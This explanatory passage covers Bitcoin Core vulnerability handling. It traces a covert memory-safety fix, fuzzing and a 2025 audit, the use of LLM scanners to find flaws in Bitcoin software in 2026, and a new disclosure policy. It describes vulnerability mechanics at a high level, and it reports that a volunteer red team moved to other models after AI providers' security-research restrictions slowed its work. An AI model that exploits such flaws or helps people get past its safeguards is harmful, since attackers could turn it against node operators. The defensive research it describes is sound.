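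The attack was also expensive. Even an invalid block needed a valid proof of work, which is evidence that its miner had done the required computing. Protos' *Bitcoin bug allowed miners to run code on other people’s nodes* pointed out that the block would have earned no reward to cover the electricity. When Fields reported the flaw, the reward for a valid block was 3.125 new bitcoins plus fees.

However, the cost per block was the same regardless of the number of victims, and an attacker could in principle have sent one block to many nodes before honest miners found the next. Someone who badly wanted to disrupt Bitcoin, or who had bet on a fall in its price, might have paid that cost.

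### The covert fix and its reviewers

Wuille, under the username sipa, opened the pull request *Improve parallel script validation error debug logging* (sipa, 2024) on 18 October 2024, fifteen days before Fields reported the flaw. It addressed a real shortcoming, since nodes gave detailed reasons for a failed script check only when they ran without background threads. The Block nevertheless reported that Wuille had deliberately given the fix a title about debug logging to avoid alerting attackers.

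On 6 November, Wuille added the security fix to this existing pull request and said only that the new version went "a little bit further" by making the logging uniform. This version removed the early returns, so an invalid block would pass through the rest of the function, including the wait for the background threads, before the node rejected it. The pull request provided better cover than an invented excuse would have, because it had a true purpose and people were already reviewing it.

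The next morning maflcko objected to removing the early returns, which was the part of the change that fixed the flaw. maflcko wrote that removing them made the code "more verbose, complex and brittle", and proposed keeping them and adding a small logging function, which would have kept the flaw too. Wuille answered on 11 November that the changes to the program's flow served only to make the debug output consistent and testable, and that "the code would be correct without them". This was misleading at best, because without them a miner could still crash the node. Five days later maflcko approved the change, and the project merged it on 3 December.

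The secrecy worked. The fix was public for eighteen months and several experienced reviewers read it line by line, but nobody is known to have worked out in public what it was for. There was also good reason to stay silent until 29.0 came out, because an announcement would have shown miners how to crash nodes before their operators had a fixed release to install.

But hiding the purpose of the fix made review less reliable. maflcko's objection was sound given the information available. Poinsot agreed with it in May 2026, and wrote that removing the early returns "was really only to covertly fix the vulnerability". A reviewer who cannot know why a change was made may convince others to remove the protection it adds. The protection could also have been lost after the merge. The two objects were still in the wrong order, so any contributor who tidied the function by restoring an early return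 could have unknowingly reintroduced the flaw.

### Eighteen months without a backport

On 6 May 2026, the day after the disclosure, the project merged a small change by Poinsot that properly fixed the flaw. It created the data before the control object, so that the function would destroy the data last. Bitcoin Optech described the change as addressing the root cause. Maintainers prepared backports for four older release series at once, and darosior's backport to 28.x replaced a single line of code.

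The covert fix, by contrast, had changed sixteen files, so carrying it over to older versions would have been awkward. In November 2024 the project still maintained 26.x, 27.x and 28.x, and could have repaired all three with something close to Poinsot's one-line change. But a change that small, in that place, would have let an attentive reader find the flaw.

Bitcoin Core released version 28.4 on 18 March 2026, more than sixteen months after Fields's report, and it was still vulnerable. The project advises anyone who cannot move to the newest major version to install the latest point release of the newest major version they can run. An operator who followed this advice and installed 28.4 was running software with a high-severity flaw that Fields had already reported, and had no way to find out. The fix reached the 28.x source code seventeen days after that line's end of life.

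No one is known to have used the flaw against a node, but secrecy most easily protects nodes from flaws that are this hard to find and this costly to exploit.

### How many nodes were still exposed

When the project published the advisory on 5 May 2026, a safe version had been available for almost thirteen months, but a large share of the network had not installed it. The Block cited an estimate of about 43%, based on a dashboard run by Clark Moody. *Easily Explaining Bitcoin Core's Memory Bug* put the share at just over 32%, using data from bitref.com. The difference shows that these counts are rough, but by either one, around a third of nodes or more were open to an attack that anyone could now read about.

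Some coverage made the flaw sound more novel than it was. Gögge had called it "the first ever memory safety issue", meaning a bug in which a program misuses its own memory. The Block explained that this meant the first in about two years of public advisories, but Protos applied the phrase to Bitcoin Core as a whole. The project had fixed an earlier memory safety bug, CVE-2017-18350, in November 2017.

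The disclosure does not seem to have persuaded many of the remaining operators to upgrade. In the Karlsruhe count of October 2026, 43.6% of public Bitcoin Core nodes were running unsupported versions, 28.x or older, which are almost exactly the versions with this flaw. This figure is not directly comparable with the May estimates, because monitoring sites find and count nodes differently. Still, if most of the exposed operators had upgraded, the share should have been far lower five months later.

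These counts weaken the argument for waiting until a line's end of life, because many of the operators the delay was meant to protect still had not upgraded five months after that date. An earlier warning would have most helped the people on 28.x who did install updates. They had upgraded to 28.4 in the spring of 2026 and would probably have installed a fix if the project had given them one.

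## 2025: review, fuzz testing and an outside audit

CVE-2024-52911 had been in Bitcoin Core for more than seven years when Cory Fields reported it. During that time developers reviewed each other's changes, ran automated tests on them, and used fuzzers, programs that feed code huge numbers of malformed inputs to see what breaks it. In 2025 the security firm Quarkslab carried out the first public outside audit. Its engineers spent 100 working days on the code and reported nothing that the project counts as a vulnerability, but at least one flaw that an AI scanner found in 2026 was already in the code at the time.

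### Review and ordinary tests

Reviewers post "Concept ACK" on a pull request if they like the idea of the change. If they have checked the code, they post "ACK" with the identifier of the exact version they checked, and they have to review it again if the author changes anything.

A patch from August 2026 is an example of close review. In *net_processing* (instagibbs, 2026), Gregory Sanders proposed that a node process repeated announcements of a transaction only once per message. The reviewer l0rinc noticed that the patch could make the node ignore an announcement if one of a different type came before it, and Sanders changed the patch within hours. Two other reviewers thought the change unnecessary but harmless, and fanquake merged the patch two days after Sanders opened it.

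All this attention went to 77 new lines of code. Older code gets much less unless someone proposes to change it, and Bitcoin Core still has a lot of code from its early years. Bitcoin Magazine says it can be scary to touch code "that no one understands anymore". Rewriting such code often exposes bugs but can also create them.

The project also has hundreds of unit tests, in which a developer chooses an input for a single function and states the expected result. Functional tests start one or more complete nodes and check how they behave, which takes longer but can catch bugs in how different parts work together. Both kinds run automatically on every proposed change. Both are limited because a developer has to think of a situation before writing a test for it.

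### How fuzzing works

Fuzzing partly avoids this weakness because a program generates the inputs. The fuzzer starts with a collection of inputs called a corpus. It takes one, mutates it (by flipping bits, say, or splicing in part of another input), runs the code on the result and records which parts of the code ran. If the mutated input reached a part that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the corpus to mutate again later. If the code crashes or hangs, the fuzzer reports the input so a developer can reproduce the failure.

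To fuzz a program, someone first has to write a fuzz target, a short piece of code that turns raw bytes into operations for the program to perform. Bitcoin Core has more than 200 of them. One of them, process_message, treats the bytes as a message from another node. It reads the message type from the beginning, uses the rest as the content and passes both to the function that processes such messages.

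Bitcoin Core's fuzzing guide shows an input that the fuzzer saved while running this target. It consists of 14 bytes, which are the word "block", a zero byte, and eight more bytes, seven of which have the highest possible value. A real block's header alone is 80 bytes, but the fuzzer kept the input because it reached new code when the target passed it on as a block message.

Random changes are very unlikely to turn those 14 bytes into a valid block. The documentation of Fuzzamoto, a newer fuzzing tool for Bitcoin nodes, explains some of the reasons. A block header has to contain the hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) of an earlier block, and a transaction has to spend outputs that exist. A node also ignores some messages unless it has asked for them. A target like process_message is therefore good at testing how a node rejects invalid data, but much worse at testing how it handles a series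 of valid messages.

Many bugs don't cause a crash, so developers also give the fuzzer rules that should always hold. Slides from Brink (2023), an organisation that funds Bitcoin developers, list several kinds. For instance, decoding an encoded message should return the original, and two implementations of the same function should give the same answer. The slides also cover sanitizers, tools that add checks to a test version of the program and stop it when it misuses memory, for example by reading memory it has already released.

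### A bug that fuzzing found, and code that it missed

Fuzzing led to the discovery of CVE-2024-35202, the flaw that could have let an attacker crash every publicly reachable node. It was in the code for compact blocks, which save bandwidth by letting a node announce a new block with a short identifier in place of each transaction. The receiving node rebuilds the block from transactions it already has, and its peer sends any missing ones in a message called blocktxn. If the rebuilt block was wrong, the node asked for the full block but kept its unfinished copy. A second blocktxn message then made the node try to complete that copy again, which violated an assertion and shut the node down.

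According to Bitcoin Magazine, the discovery involved separating the compact-block code from the code around it and writing a fuzz target for that part alone. The vulnerability record published by CIRCL (2024), a computer security centre in Luxembourg, dates from October 2024 and links the fix to version 25.0, which came out in May 2023.

A fuzz target that runs for 5,000 hours without a failure may still fail in the next 5,000, so the project fuzzes continuously, partly on Google's OSS-Fuzz service and partly on contributors' own machines. Brink alone provides more than a million processor-hours a year, equivalent to about 114 processor cores running day and night. Bitcoin Magazine estimates that fuzzing has found hundreds of bugs in Bitcoin Core, possibly thousands, though many were unrelated to security and some were caught in pull requests before the code was merged.

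But this computing power does not help test code that no fuzz target reaches. In December 2023 Poinsot pointed out in *PoC* (darosior, 2023) that the project had no fuzz target for its main consensus engine, the code that decides which blocks are valid. This code is hard to fuzz because blocks need a valid proof of work, which a fuzzer cannot produce by mutation, and the node has to store them on disk. Gögge had found a way to replace the proof-of-work check during tests, and Poinsot proposed two experimental targets that used this method.

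CVE-2024-52911 was in this engine, which helps explain why fuzzers had missed it. A sanitizer can detect that kind of memory error only if a test runs the faulty code under the right conditions, which here included the background threads reading the data at a particular moment.

Fuzzamoto, which Gögge develops, runs a complete node and mutates sequences of actions, such as opening a connection, sending a message or changing the system time. This should make it better at finding bugs that depend on several steps. Brink (2026) reported that one of the first test scenarios found a bug by combining commands to the node in unusual sequences.

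### The Quarkslab audit

Brink paid for the audit with donations. It was coordinated by the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which arranges security audits of open-source software. Three Quarkslab engineers, Robin David, Nicolas Surbayrole and Mihail Kirov, worked on the audit between May and September 2025. Gögge and Poinsot, who had signed the 2024 disclosure policy, gave technical support. Before the review began, two of the Quarkslab engineers spent a week in London with the developers to learn how the program works, according to Brink (2025). OSTIF announced the results on 19 November in *Bitcoin Core Audit Complete!* (2025).

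The program was too large to cover in 100 days, so Brink and Quarkslab agreed to focus on the peer-to-peer layer, the code through which nodes exchange messages and where most attacks on the network would start. The audit also covered the mempool (a node's store of transactions waiting for a block), peer and blockchain management, and the rules for accepting transactions and blocks.

The auditors spent a third of their time reading code, especially the code for threads and transaction validation. They spent another third testing the running program with the project's existing tools, and the rest on kinds of fuzzing that developers had seldom or never tried on Bitcoin Core. They did not test with Fuzzamoto, which was outside the agreed scope, but thought it was probably the most promising way to find deeper bugs.

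| Severity | Findings |
|---|---|
| Critical | 0 |
| High | 0 |
| Medium | 0 |
| Low | 2 |
| Informational | 13 |

Even the two low-severity findings were not vulnerabilities under Bitcoin Core's criteria. Brink wrote that the goal had not been a "stamp of approval", yet it took the results as confirmation that the code was "exceptionally well-tested". In its annual engineering report, Brink went further and called the audit a sign that the project's review and testing culture was working. That is a broad conclusion to draw from 100 days of auditing part of the program. Quarkslab was more careful and limited its verdict to a specific scope and to the attacks with the greatest impact.

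The timing also helped, because Wuille's covert fix for CVE-2024-52911 had come out in 29.0 a few weeks before the auditors started. The bug involved both threads and block validation, which the auditors read closely.

The audit's fuzz targets may be its most lasting product. In February 2026 David submitted one called connect_block, in the pull request *fuzz* (RobinDavid, 2026). It tests the function that checks a block and all its transactions against the consensus rules, which had contained CVE-2024-52911. Another contributor reworked the target at the end of July, in a pull request also titled *fuzz* (marcofleon, 2026), and it is now in the project's development code (Bitcoin Core, *connect_block.cpp*, 2026).

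Two more fuzz targets from the audit let the fuzzer trigger a reorganisation, in which a node abandons its latest blocks for a competing branch with more work behind it. The pull request that added them, also titled *fuzz*, lists functions that no fuzz test had reached as of mid-2025, including those that undo a block and then update the mempool. This gap was surprising after more than a decade of fuzzing, because reorganisations happen in normal operation and an error in handling them can stop a miner.

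### Flaws that were already in the code

The clearest case of a flaw the auditors could have found is CVE-2026-117348, the node stall that Project Loupe, an automated LLM-based scanner, reported in July 2026. Sanders fixed it in the main file for processing messages from peers, so the faulty code was in the peer-to-peer layer. The flaw dates from version 29.0, according to Basis Desk's *Bitcoin Core Fixes Node Stall Flaw Found by Spiral LLM* (2026), an AI-written summary of the official advisory. Version 29.0 came out before the audit began, and the flaw was still present in 30.x and 31.x, so the auditors had access to the faulty code unless they worked from an outdated version.

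The flaw probably came in with *p2p*, a change to how nodes find the missing parents of orphan transactions. It made nodes treat every peer that announced an orphan as a possible source for its parents, so that one uncooperative peer could not hold up the transaction. This made nodes harder to censor but, if it did introduce the flaw, also easier to stall. A reviewer checking whether the new method found the parents reliably could easily have missed what would happen if a peer announced the same orphan 50,000 times.

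Ordinary fuzzing was also poorly suited to finding this flaw. The fuzzer would have had to create a valid orphan with many missing parents and then repeat its identifier thousands of times. Each entry is 36 bytes, so the full attack message is about 1.8 megabytes. Repeated entries mostly run code that the first entry has already run, so a fuzzer that keeps inputs when they reach new code has little to guide it towards longer lists. The attack also slows the node without crashing it, and a fuzzer reports a slowdown only if someone has set a suitable time limit.

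Quarkslab's engineers had about 33 working days to read code across several large parts of the program, and they gave priority to attacks that could do more damage than a stall of a dozen seconds. Loupe reported the flaw ten months after the audit had ended, when better models were available. This one flaw therefore does not show that a language model reads code better than the engineers do. But Brink was also mistaken if it took a clean result to mean that the peer-to-peer code had no medium-severity flaws left.

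The evidence is weaker for the three flaws the project disclosed on 28 October 2026. Two of them let an attacker use up a node's memory by sending it data. The third was an overflow in undo data, the records a node needs to reverse a block. Daodu (2026), in *Bitcoin News*, reported that the fixes also went into 29.5, so the 29.x line must have had these flaws at some point. Point releases mainly carry fixes, so the flaws were probably there from 29.0 onwards.

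A high-severity flaw, CVE-2025-62861, was already in the code when the audit began. According to Basis Desk's *Bitcoin Core Discloses High-Severity TRUC Bug* (2026), it affected versions 28.0 to 28.2, 29.0 and 29.1, and could stop a miner's node from creating blocks after a reorganisation. EconoTimes explained that the node could restore transactions to its mempool incorrectly. The mempool was within the auditors' scope, and fuzz tests did not yet cover the function that updates it after a reorganisation. A new fuzz test for that function might still have missed the flaw, because the fuzzer would have had to produce a special type of transaction.

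The developers knew of other flaws in the code at the time. The two disk-filling attacks that Gögge had reported in 2022 were still possible for about the first two months of the audit. Both came through the peer-to-peer layer, yet Quarkslab reported no vulnerabilities. The auditors may have missed these flaws. But Gögge was advising the auditors, and they may have agreed to leave out flaws that the project knew about and was still keeping secret.

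## March to August 2026: AI scanners reach Bitcoin software

In the spring and summer of 2026, two groups began using LLMs to search Bitcoin's open-source programs for vulnerabilities. Spiral, the Bitcoin unit of the payments company Block, started Project Loupe around March and has scanned continuously since May. In August the Bitcoin Red Team, a group of 16 volunteers, produced 4,962 findings about 390 projects in roughly a day. Some of the flaws that AI users reported that month were serious. The developers of Core Lightning, a program for fast Bitcoin payments, told operators to upgrade their nodes or disconnect them from other nodes. Maintainers also received many incorrect or duplicate reports.

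### From a suspicion to a failing test

A fuzzer tests code by running it. An LLM reads the source text, including the names and comments, and can point out that a loop has no upper limit or that a function uses a number from an untrusted source without checking it. It doesn't need a fuzz target or a lucky mutation to do this, but it can also describe a bug that doesn't exist just as confidently and in as much detail.

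Simply telling an LLM to look for bugs in a large program does not work well. Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, attributes this to how ordinary coding agents (LLMs that can also run commands and edit files) work. An agent follows one hypothesis at a time. After reading only a small part of a real project, it fills its context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. It then has to condense what it has read and loses details.

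Loupe avoids this by dividing the work. According to Project Loupe's *loupe-cli 0.1.0*, the scanner downloads a project and starts one agent session for each source file, so a large project can take hundreds or thousands of sessions. Loupe prompts the agent to list every exploitable bug in its file, the most severe first. For Bitcoin programs, the agent can also look up specifications and the history of earlier changes. This helps because a bug is a difference between what a program does and what it should do, and the code shows only what it does.

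Next, the agent has to write a test that fails on the current code. The double-spending bug of 2018, CVE-2018-17144, can serve as an example, although people found it without AI. An agent reading version 0.16.2 might have noticed that the node no longer checked blocks for transactions that spend the same output twice, but a later step could still have caught the problem. To find out, the agent could have written a test that builds such a block, sends it to a node and expects the node to reject it. If the output spent twice came from an earlier block, the node would have accepted the new block and the test would have failed. With Matt Corallo's one-word fix the test would pass, and the developers could keep it to stop the bug from returning. The test would also have shown whether awemany was right to guess, in the original report, that an assertion kept anyone from creating coins.

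A failing test does not prove that a flaw is a vulnerability. The test may call an internal function with a value that the program would have rejected earlier, so no attacker could supply it. Or the agent may have misunderstood what the code is for and written an incorrect test. Project Loupe's agents write the test and check that it applies to the current code. A human reviewer can then run it on a fresh copy of the project, and has to decide whether an attacker could cause the same situation on a real node. Running the test may take minutes, but the decision can take someone who knows the program well much longer.

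Requiring a test also excludes some real flaws. CVE-2024-52911 depended on the timing of background threads, so an ordinary test might pass many times in a row without exposing it. An agent could have explained the flaw correctly from the order of two lines of code and still lacked a failing test to submit.

Loupe offers two more filters, both optional. One is a second opinion from another model. By default, Anthropic's Claude scans the code and OpenAI's Codex checks the findings. Because the models come from different companies, they are less likely to make the same mistake. The checker can confirm a finding, dismiss it or call it inconclusive, and a single dismissal closes it. This spares maintainers some false reports but can discard a real flaw if the checker misjudges it. Cloudflare also recommends different models for discovery and validation, as part of a process that reduces thousands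 of raw candidates to a list people can act on.

The other filter is an optional setting that makes Loupe hold every confirmed finding until a person has read and approved it. Without that setting, Loupe sends confirmed findings straight to the project's bug tracker, if the operator has connected one.

Repeated scans also turn up the same flaw each time until someone fixes it. Before submitting a finding, the agent searches earlier findings for the same bug, which may have been worded differently or may have moved to another file. The server also computes a fingerprint from the file and the surrounding code, and drops any finding whose fingerprint it already has. Both methods check only Loupe's own records, so they cannot prevent a duplicate if a volunteer using a different tool has already reported the flaw.

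### Project Loupe

Elias Rohrer, who leads the project, gave its starting dates in a podcast, according to *AI 보안 연구 쏟아지는 거짓 양성* (채, 2026), a Korean news article about the large number of AI-generated reports. The project launched publicly in mid-May, when *Loupe* (Miller, 2026) described it as a free service that small teams could afford.

Spiral's *Meet Loupe* justifies the project on the grounds that attackers can use the newest models to look for weaknesses, while many maintainers of open-source Bitcoin software lack both the time and the tools to do the same. Block and Spiral had already been scanning several Bitcoin projects with internal AI tools and reporting what they found.

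Eight projects agreed to take part in the first tests:

| Project | What it is |
|---|---|
| Bitcoin Core | The program that most Bitcoin nodes run |
| BDK | A library for building wallets |
| LDK | A library for building Lightning applications |
| rust-bitcoin | Basic Bitcoin functions for programs written in Rust |
| Cashu | A system for private digital cash backed by bitcoin |
| Blockstream Jade | A hardware wallet, a device that stores the keys to a user's coins |
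| bitcoinj | A Bitcoin library for programs written in Java |
| SRI | Software for communication between miners and mining pools |

Spiral planned to run the first scans itself, ask the maintainers how it could report flaws better, and only then add more projects. It eventually wants maintainers to run Loupe on their own. Spiral and Block pay for the scans they carry out. Anyone else can use Loupe for free but must pay for model access, which could become expensive because the program uses one session per file.

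Bitcoin's code and the Loupe scanner are both public, so an attacker could run the same search as Spiral and keep the results secret. Publishing Loupe probably doesn't help attackers much, since most of its ability comes from models they can already use. But it means Spiral's head start on any given flaw may be short.

A scanner also collects dangerous information. Loupe's database contains descriptions of unfixed flaws, tests that trigger them and suggested repairs, so the program encrypts all of it and will not start without a key. Each agent runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with restricted network access, but the agent must still reach Anthropic's or OpenAI's servers, where the model runs. The text of a finding therefore passes through an AI company's computers, where it could also leak, before any maintainer reads it.

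Bitcoin Core was in the first group of projects. Chowdhary writes that one of Loupe's reports to it, on 8 July, described the flaw that became CVE-2026-117348. According to 채, Bitcoin Core developer Gregory Sanders verified the scanner's result before passing it to the security team.

Spiral knew that maintainers were already tired of "AI slop", low-quality AI-generated text and code that people submit without checking, and it promised to report only vulnerabilities with a test case that demonstrates them. Even so, Rohrer has admitted that some projects found the number of Loupe's reports a burden, and the team is still working to reduce false positives (reports of flaws that don't exist). The test-case requirement evidently filtered out less than Spiral had hoped. Some of the reports may also have been correct but minor. A test can show that a crash is real, but a maintainer still has to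 work out how much it matters and whether to fix it first.

### The Bitcoin Red Team's audit

The Bitcoin Red Team, led by a developer known as Calle, started after attackers exploited a flaw in the Coldcard Mk3, a hardware wallet made by Coinkite. A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses before real attackers do.

Bitcoin News describes the group's scanner as an early version of a program called a "red team agent harness". Hamilton, speaking for the group, said that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did most of the code analysis and that other models wrote up the findings. The group also used OpenAI's security scanner, with OpenAI's help. Those scans cost more, but Hamilton thought they were worthwhile for the most important parts of Bitcoin's software.

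The group had a practical reason to rely on Chinese models. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Models Used to Find Flaws in Bitcoin Ecosystem* (2026), the group had also tried models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but ran into those companies' restrictions on security research. The restrictions are meant to stop attackers, but here they slowed down volunteers who were trying to protect users, and an attacker could have switched to Kimi K3 just as easily.

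By 6 August the group had scanned 390 code repositories, and Francis (2026), in *Bitcoin Red Team Audit*, gave the breakdown by severity:

| First rating | Findings | Share of all 4,962 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 85 | 1.7% |
| High | 635 | 12.8% |
| Everything else | 4,242 | 85.5% |

These figures count the scanner's findings, which may not all be real vulnerabilities. When the volunteers reported the total, they had reproduced only about a fifth of the findings, leaving nearly 4,000 unconfirmed. To check all 4,962 in a day, each of the 16 volunteers would have had to review about 310.

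Some of the Red Team's 85 critical findings will probably have turned out to be less serious, or false. The team reached that total in about a day, and it is more than three times the number of advisories, of any severity, on Bitcoin Core's list in September 2026. However, wallets and small libraries get much less review than Bitcoin Core, and a wallet that leaks its keys deserves a critical rating.

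The number of valid findings is not publicly known. In late November, 채 still described the 85 as critical by their first rating. According to ChinaTechNews, developers did confirm significant vulnerabilities, but the group reported its findings privately and did not disclose which projects they affected, so the totals don't show whether any concerned Bitcoin Core. The group examined wallets, libraries and Lightning software, and most of its 4,962 findings must have been about other programs.

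Calle had no doubt about the result and described a collision between "decades of human open source slop" and two weeks of Kimi K3. Calle also thought that how quickly a project responded showed how healthy it was. That is true of a project that never answers, but it is less fair to one whose only maintainer answers late because they have a dozen reports to read, most of which nobody has reproduced.

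### Core Lightning: upgrade or go offline

The clearest public result of the summer's scanning came from Core Lightning, which many people run alongside a Bitcoin node. Lightning is a network for fast, cheap payments. Two users lock bitcoins into a shared channel with one transaction on the blockchain. They can then pay each other by signing updated balances, and only the last one has to go on the blockchain when they close the channel. If one user publishes an old balance that favours them, the other has a limited time to object and claim the coins.

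A Lightning node therefore has to keep watching the blockchain and hold the keys to its coins on an internet-connected computer. A flaw that only stalls a Bitcoin node for a while could cost a Lightning node's owner money. If an attacker can keep the Lightning node from running until the time to object has passed, a dishonest partner may get away with publishing an old balance.

Core Lightning had already been fuzzed before LLM scanners examined it in August. In May 2026, *Vulnerability Disclosure* described a crash found this way. The program runs as several processes so that a crash in one does not stop the others, but some crashes can still bring down the whole node. The fuzz target generated well-formed requests to open a channel, and one of them violated an assertion that was too strict. The developers fixed this in version 26.04. LLM scanners do not need a separate target for each type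 of message, and in August they covered much more of the program at once.

Security reports began to arrive early that month. Blockstream's *Core Lightning 26.06.7 Is Out. Upgrade When You Can* (2026) thanks sixteen sources for them, including Project Loupe, the Bitcoin Red Team, Calle, Sanders and an account whose name suggests an AI agent. Blockstream, which leads Core Lightning's development, does not say which reports were AI-generated, but 채 writes that the developers had to pick out the real problems from a stream of AI-generated reports. Nine people then worked on the fixes.

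They had a release ready about three weeks after the first reports. On 28 August, Bitcoin Optech passed on a notice from the developer Christian Decker that version 26.06.7 would follow within about 24 hours. Decker advised operators who did not want to upgrade to restart their nodes with the "--offline" setting. In this mode a node neither makes nor accepts connections to other Lightning nodes, so an attacker cannot send it messages. It still follows the blockchain and can respond if a partner tries to cheat, but it can't send, receive or forward payments.

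The Defiant's *Core Lightning Tells Node Operators To Go Offline, With No Patch Published* pointed out that, with this notice, the developers had told everyone about dangerous flaws in Core Lightning before anyone could install the fix. For the first hours, operators could protect their nodes only by disconnecting them.

The developers published 26.06.7 as signed binaries, which computers can run but people cannot easily read. They also withheld the source code and all technical details for 14 days, until 11 September. Blockstream's reason was that a patch shows attackers which code has changed. Attackers can compare binaries too, but that takes more skill and time, though LLMs may be making it easier.

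This was almost the reverse of Bitcoin Core's covert fixes, because Core Lightning's users knew they had to upgrade urgently but could not see the code. Core Lightning's method gives operators a much better chance to protect themselves and limits the secrecy to two weeks.

For two weeks, nobody outside the project could compile the source of 26.06.7 and compare the result with the download, so operators had to trust the developers' signatures and check the match afterwards. Those who refused to run a program they couldn't inspect could keep their nodes offline, but then they went up to two weeks without payments. Blockstream also declared all earlier releases unsupported, so nobody could stay on an older release series and wait for a backport.

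Decker had said in the notice that the project knew of no active exploitation. Reports of attacks on unpatched nodes came later, which supports the decision to warn people early. An attacker could have worked from the binaries or, as the reporters had done, scanned the old public code with an LLM, so the attacks do not show that withholding the source failed.

Operators who upgraded to the August release were still running software that an attacker could crash repeatedly. In November, CoinLab's *Core Lightning fixes bug that could repeatedly crash nodes* (2026) reported that the flaw affected every version from 0.12.0 to 26.06.7. An earlier patch had missed a second way to trigger the crash, and version 26.06.8 completed the repair.

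Two other payment programs had security releases in the last week of August. The release for Eclair, another Lightning program, fixed several bugs that malicious nodes could exploit. The one for BTCPay Server, which merchants use to accept bitcoin, fixed problems that mattered most on servers with several users. Bitcoin Optech does not attribute either release to AI scanning, so the timing may be a coincidence.

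### Real flaws and the work of finding them among false ones

In late May, the researcher Taylor Hornby, working with an AI-assisted audit system, discovered a four-year-old flaw in another cryptocurrency, Zcash. The flaw was in Orchard, one of the protocols Zcash uses to let users hide the sender, recipient and amount of a payment. Because Orchard hides the amounts, an attacker could reportedly have exploited the flaw to create counterfeit coins that nobody could detect. Bitcoin's double-spending bug of 2018 would have left evidence, since the amounts on Bitcoin's blockchain are public and anyone can add them up. Zcash's developers fixed the flaw before they disclosed it.

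In February 2026, an AI-assisted review found a critical weakness in how a planned change to the XRP Ledger, another cryptocurrency network, would check signatures. The developers had not yet activated the change, so nobody was at risk. Researchers also found a high-risk flaw that year in Nethermind, a program for running Ethereum nodes. Together with the Core Lightning release, these cases show that AI scanners can find real flaws. They don't show how often a scanner is right, since false reports rarely make the news.

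That rate matters a great deal to maintainers. 채 reports that they received thousands of findings that a person had to check, and that false and poorly supported findings made real security problems hard to see. If a competent developer needed half an hour to judge each of the Red Team's 4,962 findings, about a day of scanning would create about 2,480 hours of work, or well over a year of full-time work for one person.

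Spread over 390 projects, however, that is less than seven hours each. Most projects would gladly give up a working day for a free security audit, even one with many mistakes. But the findings and the people are spread unevenly across projects. One person has written almost all of HWI, a program that connects Bitcoin Core to hardware wallets, and in August 2026 Ava Chow announced that it would soon receive only maintenance. A project like this may have nobody to spare for even a day. Calle warned users against relying on software that nobody maintains.

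Secrecy makes it slower to sort real reports from false ones. If someone reports an ordinary bug in public, any contributor can try to reproduce it and close the report if it is wrong. Only the few people with access to private security reports can check a suspected vulnerability, and each false report takes time away from their work on real ones. A report with a working test takes much less time to check, so Spiral's rule is a sensible minimum for anyone who sends AI-generated findings, even though it did not prevent complaints.

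Duplicate reports are a smaller nuisance and can be useful. A fifth description of the same crash adds no technical information, but if several people with different tools have found it within a few weeks, the maintainer should assume that an attacker can find it too.

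## 22 October 2026: what the new policy says

By the autumn of 2026, Bitcoin Core was getting more reports of flaws that other people could easily rediscover. On 22 October, its developers merged Antoine Poinsot's proposed change to the disclosure policy on the project's website. For flaws they label "easily discoverable", the developers now promise to fix every maintained version as soon as possible and publish an advisory with the fix. All other flaws stay under the rules Poinsot announced in July 2024.

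Poinsot argued in the public discussion that LLMs have made some flaws much easier to find and covert fixes easier to recognise. Keeping such a flaw secret therefore gives users little protection and delays the fix.

### The "easily discoverable" label

A flaw qualifies if someone could find it with minimal effort, for example by giving a simple prompt to an LLM. NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Core Speeds Up Bug Fixes As AI Changes Disclosure Rules* (2026) pointed out that the category also covers flaws that are easy to find by other means. These would presumably include a crash that anyone could trigger by running one of the project's public fuzz targets for an hour.

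The label also doesn't depend on how the person who reported the flaw found it. The headline of Radar Digital's *Bitcoin Core speeds up fixes for AI-discovered flaws* (2026) is misleading here, although the article explains that the label does not depend only on AI. An obscure bug that took a researcher months to find with a specialised AI system might well stay under embargo, while a missing check that a person noticed on a first reading might get the label.

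Maintainers assign the label at triage, when they first assess a new report, according to AiSeek's *Bitcoin Core Alters Bug Disclosure Policy as AI Audits Surface 4,962 Findings* (2026), an automated summary that relies heavily on a CoinDesk article. The label is separate from the severity rating and is a guess about how easily an attacker could find the flaw. 채 reported that CVE-2026-117348, the node stall Project Loupe found, was rated medium and carried the label.

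Low- and high-severity flaws can carry it too, because the new rule overrides the whole severity-based timetable. For a low-severity flaw, the main gain is the backport, which gives operators on older release lines a fix by the time the details are published. For a high-severity flaw, the change is much larger, because the developers would be describing a serious attack when hardly anyone had installed the fix.

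Critical flaws remain outside the timetable, presumably even those that are easy to find, and the developers still decide case by case how to handle them. They could still announce only part of the danger at first, as they did with the double-spending bug in 2018.

The developers also have discretion over the label. According to NewsBTC, the policy allows them to classify a flaw as easily discoverable and promises a fast fix only once they have done so. Outsiders can't check a decision to withhold the label until the embargo ends, because they don't know about the flaw before then.

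Bitcoin Core's old policy page already stated that an issue could be "considered serious, yet not require embargo", so the developers could have released a quick fix with an advisory without changing any rule. The new policy commits them to doing so for one group of flaws, which lets operators plan around it and critics hold the project to it.

### How little effort is "minimal"?

The definition does not specify a model, a prompt or a number of attempts, and each of these could change the answer.

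The choice of model matters because models improve quickly. A flaw that no public model could find in May might be easy for a new one to find in November. If the team judges a flaw only at triage, the flaw could stay under a year-long embargo after the reason for the embargo has gone. The same problem affects flaws assessed before the label existed. It would make sense to run each important new model on the code behind every secret flaw and reconsider the flaws it finds, but the policy doesn't include this step.

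Deciding what makes a prompt simple is just as hard. "List the exploitable bugs in this file" is simple. So is "Can a peer make this loop run 200,000 times?", but only someone who already suspected the flaw would ask it. The people triaging a report have just read an explanation of the flaw, so they may easily overestimate how obvious it is. Project Loupe's prompts resemble the first example, but one scan can take hundreds of sessions. The label on CVE-2026-117348 suggests that the team does not consider a search of that size too much effort.

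The number of attempts makes a large difference. Suppose a model finds a certain flaw in one run out of fifty, and the runs are independent. Someone who tried the prompt once or twice would probably conclude that the flaw was hard to find. But an attacker who ran it 50 times would have a 64% chance of finding the flaw at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and after 200 runs the chance would be 98%. The attacker would also have to pick the real flaw out of the false findings, which might be most of the work. It is unclear whether that sorting counts towards the effort.

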